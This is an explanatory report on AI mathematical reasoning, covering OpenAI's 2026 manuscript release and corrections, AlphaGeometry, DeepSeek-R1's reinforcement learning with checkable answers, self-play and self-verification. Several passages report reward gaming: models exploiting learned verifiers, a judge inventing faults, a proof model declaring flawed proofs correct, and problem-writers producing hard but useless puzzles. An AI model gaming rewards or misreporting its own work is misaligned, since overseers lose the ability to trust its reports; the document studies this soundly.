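The first corrections came within a day. On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the release, but that is not a reliable estimate of the overall error rate, since hardly anyone had had time to read the rest.

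Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He considered only seven relevant and found just one with a Lean proof (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first.

A later article, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), still gives the share with Lean proofs as about 42%. It quotes Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Without them, other mathematicians can't tell how selective the release was or which kinds of problem the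 model can't solve.

Readability is a separate problem. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems and would have rejected it if he were a journal editor. A Lean proof could settle whether such a result is true, but it wouldn't help him understand the argument or use it elsewhere.

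The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science. An independent panel of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but hasn't endorsed the findings, according to the International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

Lean lets outsiders check a proof without trusting the company behind it. For example, anyone can download and check plby's *Erdos90*, a Lean proof of an earlier OpenAI result that disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. Formalising a proof needn't take long. OpenAI said its model spent 88 hours on a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, and another 17 hours formalising and verifying it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving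 problems that stumped researchers*.

### Does the credit belong to the solver or the model?

AlphaGeometry's engine solved 14 problems alone and 25 with the language model. GPT-4 alone solved none. Subtraction can't divide the credit for the 25, because neither part does well without the other. Subtracting the engine's score leaves 11 problems for the language model, but subtracting GPT-4's score leaves all 25 for the engine.

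Replacing the model with something simpler is more informative. Trinh and colleagues replaced it with their hand-written rules, which solved 18 problems when given 250 parallel workers for an hour and a half. On that evidence, using the model led to seven more solved problems than using the best simple substitute.

In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) revisited Wu's method, a technique from the 1970s that turns geometry into polynomial equations. Trinh and colleagues had reported that it solved ten problems. Combined with other classical techniques and no neural network, it solved 21. Adding Wu's method to AlphaGeometry raised the total to 27.

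Duan and colleagues went further and added extra points at random. Their program ran on ordinary processors without a neural network and solved 25 of the 30 problems. When it favoured points with some special property, such as a midpoint that happens to fall on a circle, it solved 28.

This doesn't show that AlphaGeometry's model was guessing, because Duan and colleagues also built a better engine. It took an average of 1.75 seconds per problem, compared with 42.77 for the original, and could detect when two differently named points were the same. A faster engine can test more proposals in the same time, so it can succeed even if many more of them are bad. The 30 problems were also fairly easy, with an average difficulty of 2.85 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.47 for a larger set they collected.

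Random guessing should work less well when a proof needs several new points. If one random point in 100 is useful, finding three at once takes about a million attempts. AlphaGeometry's solution to Problem 3 of the 2015 IMO added three new points.

The results for AlphaGeometry2 suggest that the model matters more on the wider set of 50 problems. Its engine was over 300 times faster than the original, but on its own it solved only 16 problems, compared with 14 for the original. Reaching 42 required the models' constructions. The models still did badly without a search. On 26 problems that needed extra points, taking only the most probable suggestion solved two, while sampling 32 suggestions solved nine.

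AlphaGeometry's model learned from proofs that the engine had generated, so part of the skill these figures seem to show is fast recall of which constructions had helped the engine before.

The model in AlphaProof can more plausibly be credited with the ideas. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who helped to grade its solutions, called one of its constructions very impressive and well beyond what he had thought possible at the time. The essay *alphaproof and the imo* is more sceptical and argues that AlphaProof still could not do anything people would consider creative. It also suggests that the formal verifier, Lean, might make the system easier to scale up. On that view, Lean contributes mostly to training, where it supplies a dependable reward, and less to any particular solution.

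In July 2025, an OpenAI model solved five of the six IMO problems in ordinary language, without Lean or any other tools. OpenAI ran the test itself, and three former medallists graded the proofs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had recently argued that the best models were improving because they relied more on symbolic tools such as code interpreters. This model evidently didn't need such tools during the test, though OpenAI didn't disclose how it had trained the model or what each problem cost.

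Nearly all of the October 2026 results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Although proofs differ from plans, results like these weaken the claim that language models can only suggest candidates for other software to work out. Kambhampati and colleagues' argument for outside verifiers has held up better. Checking the proof of the first withdrawn result in Lean would have exposed the sign error before two more manuscripts relied on it.

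## DeepSeek-R1: reinforcement learning on answers that can be checked

Lean can check every step of a proof, but only after someone has put the problem into formal language. Many problems allow a simpler check that looks at only the final answer. If the answer to a competition question is 73, a short program can check whether the model's answer is also 73. The Chinese company DeepSeek used checks of this kind to train a language model called R1-Zero, which it released in January 2025. *Nature* published the work that September.

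R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning alone, without examples of good reasoning to imitate, and the gains were stored in its weights. The proposer was DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that had trained only on web pages and e-books. The environment was a collection of problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic, and the verifier was a set of fixed rules.

### How the training works

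*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a cycle of three steps:

1. The model writes 16 solutions to a problem, each consisting of some reasoning and a final answer.
2. A rule gives each solution 1 point if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For programming problems, the rule runs the code against test cases. A second reward encourages the model to mark clearly where its reasoning begins and ends.
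3. The training procedure makes solutions that scored above the group's average more likely, and those below it less likely.

DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. It also avoided using a second model as the verifier for these problems because it had found that models learn to exploit such verifiers (see the section on reward hacking).

The method is called group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, where "policy" means the model in training. It gives each solution an advantage, which determines how strongly the training pushes that solution's probability up or down:

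advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets two right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. Other groups of eight give these values:

| Right answers | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
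|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

If all eight attempts are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing about the problem. It learns nothing from eight right answers either. The loop therefore needs problems at the edge of the model's ability, which it solves sometimes but not always. Larger groups help a little. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, a group of eight contains a right answer about 8% of the time, and a group of 16 about 15%. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), problems of medium difficulty gave the best average results in all three model settings when each kind of problem got the same number of attempts. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

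The advantage applies to a whole solution, so a lucky guess reinforces the bad reasoning that came before it. Such errors should partly cancel out over many attempts. R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million solutions (10,400 steps of 512 each), close to the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's first run. DeepSeek limited how far a single update could shift a solution's probability, and penalised the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. It replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift but did not limit how far the model could eventually move.

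An older method, proximal policy optimisation, usually trains a second model of similar size to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning ran on 512 chips for about 198 hours, and DeepSeek put the cost at $202,000, excluding the cost of building the base model.

### What changed during training

During training, R1-Zero's average score on a single attempt at the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the researchers took the most common of several answers, the score reached 86.7%. On another set of mathematics problems, accuracy at the hardest of five levels rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy at the three easiest levels reached 90–95% early and stayed there.

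DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, is built on the same base model, so it is a useful comparison. The last column shows R1, which DeepSeek developed from R1-Zero.

| Test (score in %) | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024, Chinese mathematics competition | 43.2 | 88.1 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
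| LiveCodeBench, programming contests | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot, software engineering | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval, following format instructions | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |

R1-Zero did well on the kinds of problems its rules could check and badly on the last two tests. The CNMO result is probably the most convincing, because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended. The AIME problems were already public, and DeepSeek acknowledges that its filters would have missed paraphrased copies of test questions.

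The solutions also grew longer, to hundreds or thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), although no rule rewarded length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common as at the start. One intermediate version stopped in the middle of an equation, wrote that it had reached an "aha moment", and began to re-evaluate its steps.

These changes weren't all spontaneous. "Wait" became much more frequent after step 8,000, and at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a solution. Both the length and the scores then jumped. Longer solutions also have room for more words of every kind. The model wrote more text that looks like checking, but the word counts don't measure how often the checking caught a mistake.

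R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For R1, DeepSeek collected correct solutions from R1-Zero, rewrote them in a more conversational style and used them to start a new round of training. It added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly lowered performance. Later stages kept about 600,000 correct reasoning solutions, added 200,000 other examples, and used trained models to judge qualities such as helpfulness. R1-Zero's gains thus passed to R1 through training data, as in the Seed1.5-VL loop. DeepSeek warns that R1's vivid first-person reasoning mostly reflects these design choices and isn't evidence of human-like intelligence.

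By September 2025, other researchers were trying to apply the method to existing models and to subjects beyond mathematics and programming, as Gibney (2025) reported in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

### Does the training add abilities?

DeepSeek-V3-Base had been trained on a lot of mathematics and code, including step-by-step reasoning. Some of the web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning may therefore have taught R1-Zero to solve problems that the base model could not, or it may have made R1-Zero reliably do what the base model could already do occasionally.

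To separate these possibilities, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose an untrained model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and that training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the untrained model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained one solves only A.

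Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using GRPO:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

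The model improved on the new problems mainly in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss came later. By the end, it was still getting better at the problems it practised on, with little benefit elsewhere.

The researchers also compared which problems each model could solve. The untrained model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the untrained model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the untrained model had solved all but one of those. The untrained model's success doesn't seem to come from lucky guesses. When the researchers read its solutions to six of the hardest AIME problems it had solved, they found at least one solution with sound reasoning for five of the six.

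By contrast, a version of Qwen trained on solutions from R1, a stronger model, beat the untrained model at every number of attempts. It had R1's reasoning to learn from, while the models in the main experiment could learn only from their own attempts.

AlphaGo Zero also learned only from its own attempts, but its tree search gave the network better moves to copy. R1-Zero had no such search, only a rule for picking out its best attempts. Yue and colleagues point to the enormous number of texts a model could write. If it strays far from what it learned in its initial training, it mostly produces nonsense, so it rarely finds a rewarded solution.

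*AGPO* (2026) gives a reason the range of problems a model can solve might even shrink. Probabilities must add up to one, so making known solutions more likely makes all others less likely, including correct ones it hasn't tried yet.

This evidence came mostly from models of 7 to 32 billion weights and fairly short training. The run in the table lasted 450 steps, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400, and Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would change the result. ProRL (2025) addressed that question with longer training runs.

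*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tested this more directly by following individual problems through training. A noticeable share of the problems a model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but even more solvable problems became unsolvable, so the gains didn't show in the overall score. When the researchers restricted the updates to a group of very hard problems, the model did better than the untrained one on difficult tests, even with 256 attempts.

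A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it, though. With a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt, it would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. The model may therefore have had a small chance of solving some of the newly solvable problems before the training, and a few may have been counted as newly solvable by luck. But luck wouldn't explain why the restricted training raised the overall score.

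*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that fits both sides. A long solution succeeds only if every step does, so its probability shrinks exponentially with length. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each right 60% of the time, it solves the problem about once in 27,000 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises each step to 95%, it solves the long problem 36% of the time. The model can then solve a problem that would have seemed impossible for it in any realistic test, without having learned a new kind of step.

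Studies of what happens inside the models are harder to reconcile. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* identified 13 internal features, or patterns of activity, whose link to reasoning was undetectable early in training and clear by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which outputs a model prefers but not how it represents arithmetic errors. The two papers measured different things, so both could be right. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments models learned to combine skills they already had from their initial training, but that it was still unclear how far they could learn completely new skills.

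On balance, reinforcement learning of this kind mainly makes a model more reliable, and enough added reliability lets it solve some problems it couldn't before. Training too long on the same material can also leave it unable to solve others that it once could. People who can't check the answers need reliability, because they can't pick out one right answer among 255 wrong ones. A system with a good verifier can find and use rare correct answers, so it loses more when training narrows the range of attempts.

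### Models that write their own problems

R1-Zero depended on problems and answers that people had collected. As a model improves, more of these become too easy to teach it anything. One possible solution is for the model to write its own problems. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a single model that both sets and solves programming puzzles, with Python as the verifier.

Each puzzle has a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds 3, so an input of 5 gives 13. The model can face three kinds of task:

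- **Deduction:** given the program and the input 5, work out the output.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output 13, find an input that produces it.
- **Induction:** given some inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program. Further examples, which the model hasn't seen, test the result.

Python, not the model, produces the output by running the program, so a puzzle can't have a wrong answer key. Python also rejects programs that crash or give different results when run twice. Programs that use certain sensitive packages are banned too, because they could damage the Python environment, which is also the verifier. The loop started from one program, which returned its input.

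For each new puzzle, the model makes several attempts, and their success rate determines the reward for having written it:

- If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the reward is 0.
- Otherwise, the reward is 1 − success rate.

A puzzle that the model solves in two of eight attempts gets a reward of 0.75, and one that it solves in seven of eight gets 0.125. The formula gives the highest reward to puzzles that the model almost never solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. A puzzle solved once in eight attempts gets 0.875, compared with 0.5 for one solved four times.

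Training a 7-billion-weight version of Qwen that specialises in code raised its average score on nine tests of programming and mathematics from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems scored 48.6, but some of the tests had only 30 or 40 questions, so the difference may not mean much. Larger models gained more. The 3-billion-weight model gained 5.7 points, the 7-billion one 10.2 and the 14-billion one 13.2. On puzzles like those in training, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 steps while the other two kept improving.

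The model's mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, a larger gain than in programming, although the model had practised only on code. Qwen's instruction-trained model of the same size scored 37.0 in mathematics without self-play, so much of the gain may have come from getting the model to use what it already knew. "Zero data" refers only to the puzzles, and the original Qwen model had already learned from a vast amount of human text.

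Zhao and colleagues also report an "uh-oh moment", when a version based on Meta's Llama model produced a worrying chain of thought. The verifier scored only the puzzles and their answers, so nothing in the loop would have discouraged such reasoning.

Later systems applied the idea to other environments. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), one model writes questions for a second model, which can use a search engine. As the second model improves, the first gets less reward for easy questions, which pushes it towards harder ones. *Tool-R0* (2026) does something similar for tasks that require software tools. R-Zero, another successor, has no outside checker and relies on signals such as agreement between the model's own answers, a form of self-verification covered in the next section.

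Many of these loops stall early. *J-Zero* (2026) reports that R-Zero and a related system, G-Zero, peaked in their second round and then declined. *Tool-R0* found that small models often stopped improving within a few rounds. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, treats stability as the central issue for self-play.

One cause is the reward for difficulty. According to *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), most such systems score a problem only by how often the solver succeeds, so the problem-writer learns to produce artificially complicated problems that are hard but teach nothing useful. For example, a program might apply 40 arbitrary operations to a number. The puzzle would earn a high reward because the solver would often slip, but practising it would teach little beyond careful arithmetic. Checking answers with Python doesn't filter out such puzzles, because it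 only tests whether the answer is correct.

Repetition is another cause. *R-Diverse* (2026) found that systems often check for variety only within the current batch, so the same types of problem return in later rounds. They also compare wording rather than the skills required, so they can miss that a question about trains needs the same reasoning as one about water tanks. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues that once a model has learned what it can from its own problems, further training only teaches it to imitate itself.

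*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) describes SPICE, which brings in outside material by having its model write questions about passages retrieved from a collection of documents. J-Zero instead trains its judge along with the problem-writer and the solver. It kept improving through all ten rounds that its developers ran, gaining 9.47 points on tasks with checkable answers and 11.23 on tasks without them. R-Zero improved for only two rounds before declining, but ten rounds are still too few to tell whether J-Zero has avoided the stall or only postponed it.

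## Models that check their own answers

Answer keys, Lean and Python are all external to the model they check. Many tasks, such as judging an essay or an informal argument, have no such external check, and the easiest verifier to use is then the model itself. Self-verification may work because checking is often easier than solving. For example, someone who couldn't solve a sudoku can still confirm that a completed one is right. But whatever caused the model's mistake may also stop it from noticing the mistake.

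### Asking a model to review its reasoning

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested self-correction with three prompts. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again given the review. They repeated the last two steps once.

| Model and test (% correct) | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
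|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama-2, school mathematics | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

GPT-4 and Llama-2 answered only 200 questions per test, so the smaller drops in score could be due to chance. But no model scored higher on either test after reviewing its answers, and rewording the review prompt didn't help.

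A review raises accuracy only if it corrects more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. This is harder for a more accurate model, which has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil. GPT-4 initially got 95.5% of mathematics questions right and 4.5% wrong, so to raise its accuracy, its reviews would have had to be more than 21 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

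Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues found that some of these studies had used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. With the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Nearly all of that gain could have come from the key, because each question has five options, and replacing wrong answers with random picks from the remaining options, up to twice per question, would have raised accuracy to about 88%.

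In another study, the first instruction left out details that appeared only in the review prompt. In a run with those prompts, self-correction raised the model's score on a writing task with set requirements from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues moved the details into the first instruction, the model's first answer scored 81.8, and reviewing it lowered the score to 75.1.

Having several copies of a model criticise one another raised accuracy, but less than a simple vote among independent answers. On school mathematics problems, a single answer from GPT-3.5 was correct 76.7% of the time. Three copies that debated for two rounds, producing nine answers in total, reached 83.0%, while taking the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2%.

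R-Zero, the self-play system from the previous section, trains on this kind of agreement. This works when the model's most common answer is right. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the rest over many different mistakes, the right answer will nearly always win the vote. If it makes the same mistake 50% of the time, that mistake usually wins, and training on the result makes it even more common.

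Huang and colleagues only prompted their models to check their answers. The main change since 2023 is that researchers now train models to do this. They have also worked out how to measure whether a model's checking is good enough to train on.

### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation–verification gap as the improvement in a model's answers when its own judgements reweight them. In the simplest case, the model discards the answers it judges to be wrong:

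gap = accuracy of the answers it keeps − accuracy of all its answers

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 40 are right. It then checks them and accepts 30 of the right ones and 20 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 50 it keeps, 60% are right, compared with 40% of the original 100, so the gap is 20 percentage points. A model that accepts every answer has a gap of zero, and so, on average, does one that rejects answers at random.

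If the developers retrain the model on the 50 accepted answers and it copies them faithfully, it will be right 60% of the time. With the same acceptance rates, a second round would raise that to 77%. But if the model keeps making and accepting the same mistakes, it will stay at 60%.

Song and colleagues observed something close to this when they retrained four sizes of Qwen-1.5, from 7 to 72 billion weights, on self-judged answers to school mathematics questions. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. In the first round the two smaller models improved by more than the gap, but only because retraining taught them to put answers in the required format.

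Other experiments measured the gap without retraining. The smallest models had none, even when they answered a fair number of questions correctly. For larger models, the gap, as a share of the room left for improvement, grew with the computation used in their initial training, at least for some methods of checking. The rules for checking a sudoku are simple, but a model still has to apply them reliably. On 4-by-4 sudokus, filtering raised the largest Qwen-2 model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%, while the smaller versions gained nothing.

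The researchers also had one model judge another's answers. The gap grew with a stronger judge and shrank with a stronger generator, because a stronger generator's mistakes are harder to spot. Combining different checks often widened the gap. For a Qwen-2 model with 1.5 billion weights, the gap was 5.3 points with a verdict of correct or incorrect, 2.8 with a score out of ten, and 7.7 when only answers that passed both checks were kept.

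### How selection concentrates existing ability

A filter can only select from answers the model has already produced, so retraining on the selected answers mainly makes the model more reliable at what it could already do, as training with an answer key does. Some researchers call this effect "sharpening".

Sharpening can also remove rare right answers. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 2% of attempts, using an unusual method that it usually rejects when checking its answers. It accepts only 20% of these right answers but 60% of the wrong ones, so right answers make up just 0.7% of those it keeps. If the retrained model gives right answers at that rate, its chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts falls from 87% to 49%.

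This may be why Song and colleagues saw the same pattern that Yue and colleagues found with an answer key. Over successive rounds, the models solved more problems when given only a few attempts, but fewer problems when given many. An answer key never rejects a right answer for being unusual, so self-verification adds a second way for models to lose unusual right answers.

### A model of diminishing gains

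*Mind the Gap* established that the gains fade. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a formula for how they fade. The "solver" is the model giving one answer. The "verifier" is the same model giving several answers, discarding those it scores badly and keeping the one of the rest that it assigns the highest probability.

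They assume that both improve at a rate that depends on the gap between them, and that the solver improves faster. The solver therefore catches up, which slows them both down:

gap after t rounds ≈ final gap + (initial gap − final gap) × e^(−rt)

If the gap in quality between the answers a model picks and its first attempts starts at 10 and levels off at 2, and each round of training halves the remaining distance to 2, the gap goes from 10 to 6, 4, 3 and 2.5. A larger initial gap leads to better first attempts at the end of training. If the gap levels off above zero, the model still picks better answers than it gives at the first attempt, but further training no longer helps.

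Sun and colleagues found that the uncertainty of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, closely followed such a curve over ten rounds. Uncertainty here is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to its own answers. The model's accuracy on the training problems rose from 30.3% to 45.1% in competition mathematics and from 73.4% to 88.5% in school mathematics. However, the formula was not fitted to accuracy, and a model can become more certain without becoming more accurate. Many processes that level off also fit an exponential curve, so the good fit is only weak evidence for the proposed mechanism.

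A comparison of three stages of the same small model is more useful in practice. The version already trained with reinforcement learning improved far more slowly (a fitted rate of 16) than the version with only basic training (146). The reinforcement-trained version seems to have already gained much of what self-verification could have given it.

Sun and colleagues also tried adding answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. For Llama-3.2-3B, these answers raised the final score in competition mathematics from 49.2% to 52.5% on average, and it made little difference when in training they were added. In school mathematics, they lowered the final score slightly, from 88.7% to 87.9%. DeepSeek-V3 itself scored 60.5% in competition mathematics and 91.2% in school mathematics, so Llama had little left to learn from it in school mathematics.

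### Training a model to judge

If the gap limits the gains, one remedy is to make the model better at judging its answers. Training it to solve problems might be enough, since a model that is better at mathematics should also be better at marking it. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested this on three sizes of Qwen2.5 in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (February 2026). They trained one copy of each size to solve mathematics problems and another only to say whether its own solutions were right. Each copy received 1,000 steps of the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

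| Weights | Solving, after practice at solving | Solving, after practice at judging | Judging, before training | Judging, after practice at solving | Judging, after practice at judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The solving scores are averages over six mathematics tests, and the judging scores are for solutions written by another model. Practice at judging improved the models' solving about as much as practice at solving did. Practice at solving improved judging little or not at all in the two smaller models, but it raised the largest model's judging score by 4.4 points, so the asymmetry may not hold for models as large as those companies deploy.

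The 7-billion-weight model that had practised judging also wrote about a quarter as much text per problem. Chen and colleagues think it notices sooner when a solution is going wrong. To test this, they used another model to insert mistakes into half-finished solutions, and the judging-trained model recovered from them more often than the solving-trained one. Alternating between the two kinds of practice raised average scores by 0.9 to 2.5 points over solving alone at every model size.

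Training used an answer key to determine which solutions were right, so these models' improvement relied on an outside check. The experiment is evidence about where to use known answers.

### Questions of fact

Checking seems to help less with facts. A model can't work out the name of a country's capital if it didn't learn it in training. Song and colleagues found that self-checking brought almost no improvement on trivia questions. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41.5% correctly, and filtering its answers by its own judgement added 0.3 percentage points.

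In *The Future of Facts* (May 2026), Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and tested them throughout training. The models could recognise a fact as true before they could state it. When training moved on to unrelated material, they lost the ability to state it sooner than the ability to recognise it.

Updating a fact caused a different problem. After the researchers replaced the old cure with a new one in the training text, the models gave only the new cure when asked. But when asked to check both cures, they accepted both as correct, because the text contained no statement that the old one was wrong. A loop that relied on such a model to check answers would let outdated ones through.

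Davidson and colleagues found similar gaps in large commercial models. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right about 50% of the time. When shown scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. If it judged its own answers equally well, discarding the ones it rejected would raise the share that were correct from 50% to 87%.

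That is probably too optimistic. The researchers chose the false scores, whereas a model already finds its own wrong answers plausible. This difference may explain why Song and colleagues found almost no gap, although they also used older models and different questions. Davidson and colleagues found that letting the models reason for longer didn't close the gap, but they didn't test whether models could use it to improve themselves.

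### DeepSeekMath-V2: a trained judge for informal proofs

In November 2025, DeepSeek released *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues), which applied self-verification to a harder task, writing mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Lean can't check such proofs without a translation into its formal language, and many have no final answer to compare with an answer key.

The researchers began with human judgement. Mathematicians gave each of a set of model-written proofs a score of 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor gaps, or 0 for fatally flawed. A model then learned to list a proof's faults and predict the score, with a reward of

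1 − |predicted score − expert's score|

The judge could still earn the full reward for a flawed proof by inventing a fault, as long as the score was right. The researchers therefore trained a second judge, again on experts' ratings, to check whether the faults existed and justified the score. Multiplying the first judge's reward by the second judge's rating raised the average quality of the criticism from 0.85 to 0.96, though the second judge also measured that quality.

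The judge's scores then became the reward for a proof-writing model. At first, this model tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the judge easily found flaws, much as Huang and colleagues would have predicted. The researchers responded by making it assess each proof it wrote and rewarding the assessment too. The proof counted for 76% of the reward and the assessment for 24%. If the analysis behind the verdict is sound, the rewards are:

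| Judge's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting that a proof has failed therefore pays better than bluffing, and finding the fault and fixing it pays best.

As the proofs improved, their errors became subtler and the judge began to miss them. To train the judge further without more work from the mathematicians, the system had it analyse each new proof many times, and the second judge voted on whether the reported faults were real. If enough faults were confirmed, the proof got the lowest score that any analysis had given it. If none were, it got a 1. Unclear cases were sent to experts or dropped from the training set. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human scoring entirely, and spot checks showed that its scores agreed well with the experts' judgments.

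The final system used a single model to write, judge and revise proofs. For each hard problem, it started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then revised the best proofs. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 analyses, up to a limit of 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's grading of its own work. Some of the paper's other comparisons, including one with GPT-5, used DeepSeek's own judge and are weaker evidence.

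Repeated checking is powerful if the checks fail independently. A judge with a 10% chance of detecting a certain error in one analysis has a 99.9% chance of detecting it at least once in 64 independent analyses. But if the judge has never learned to recognise that kind of error, all 64 analyses will miss it. Training the judge on its own labels could then make this failure permanent, because a proof containing the error would enter the training set with a score of 1.

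### Training on unfiltered output

All of these systems select among their outputs in some way. Without selection, repeatedly training a model on its own output can destroy what it learned. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They were worried about the internet, where models write a growing share of the text that later models will train on.

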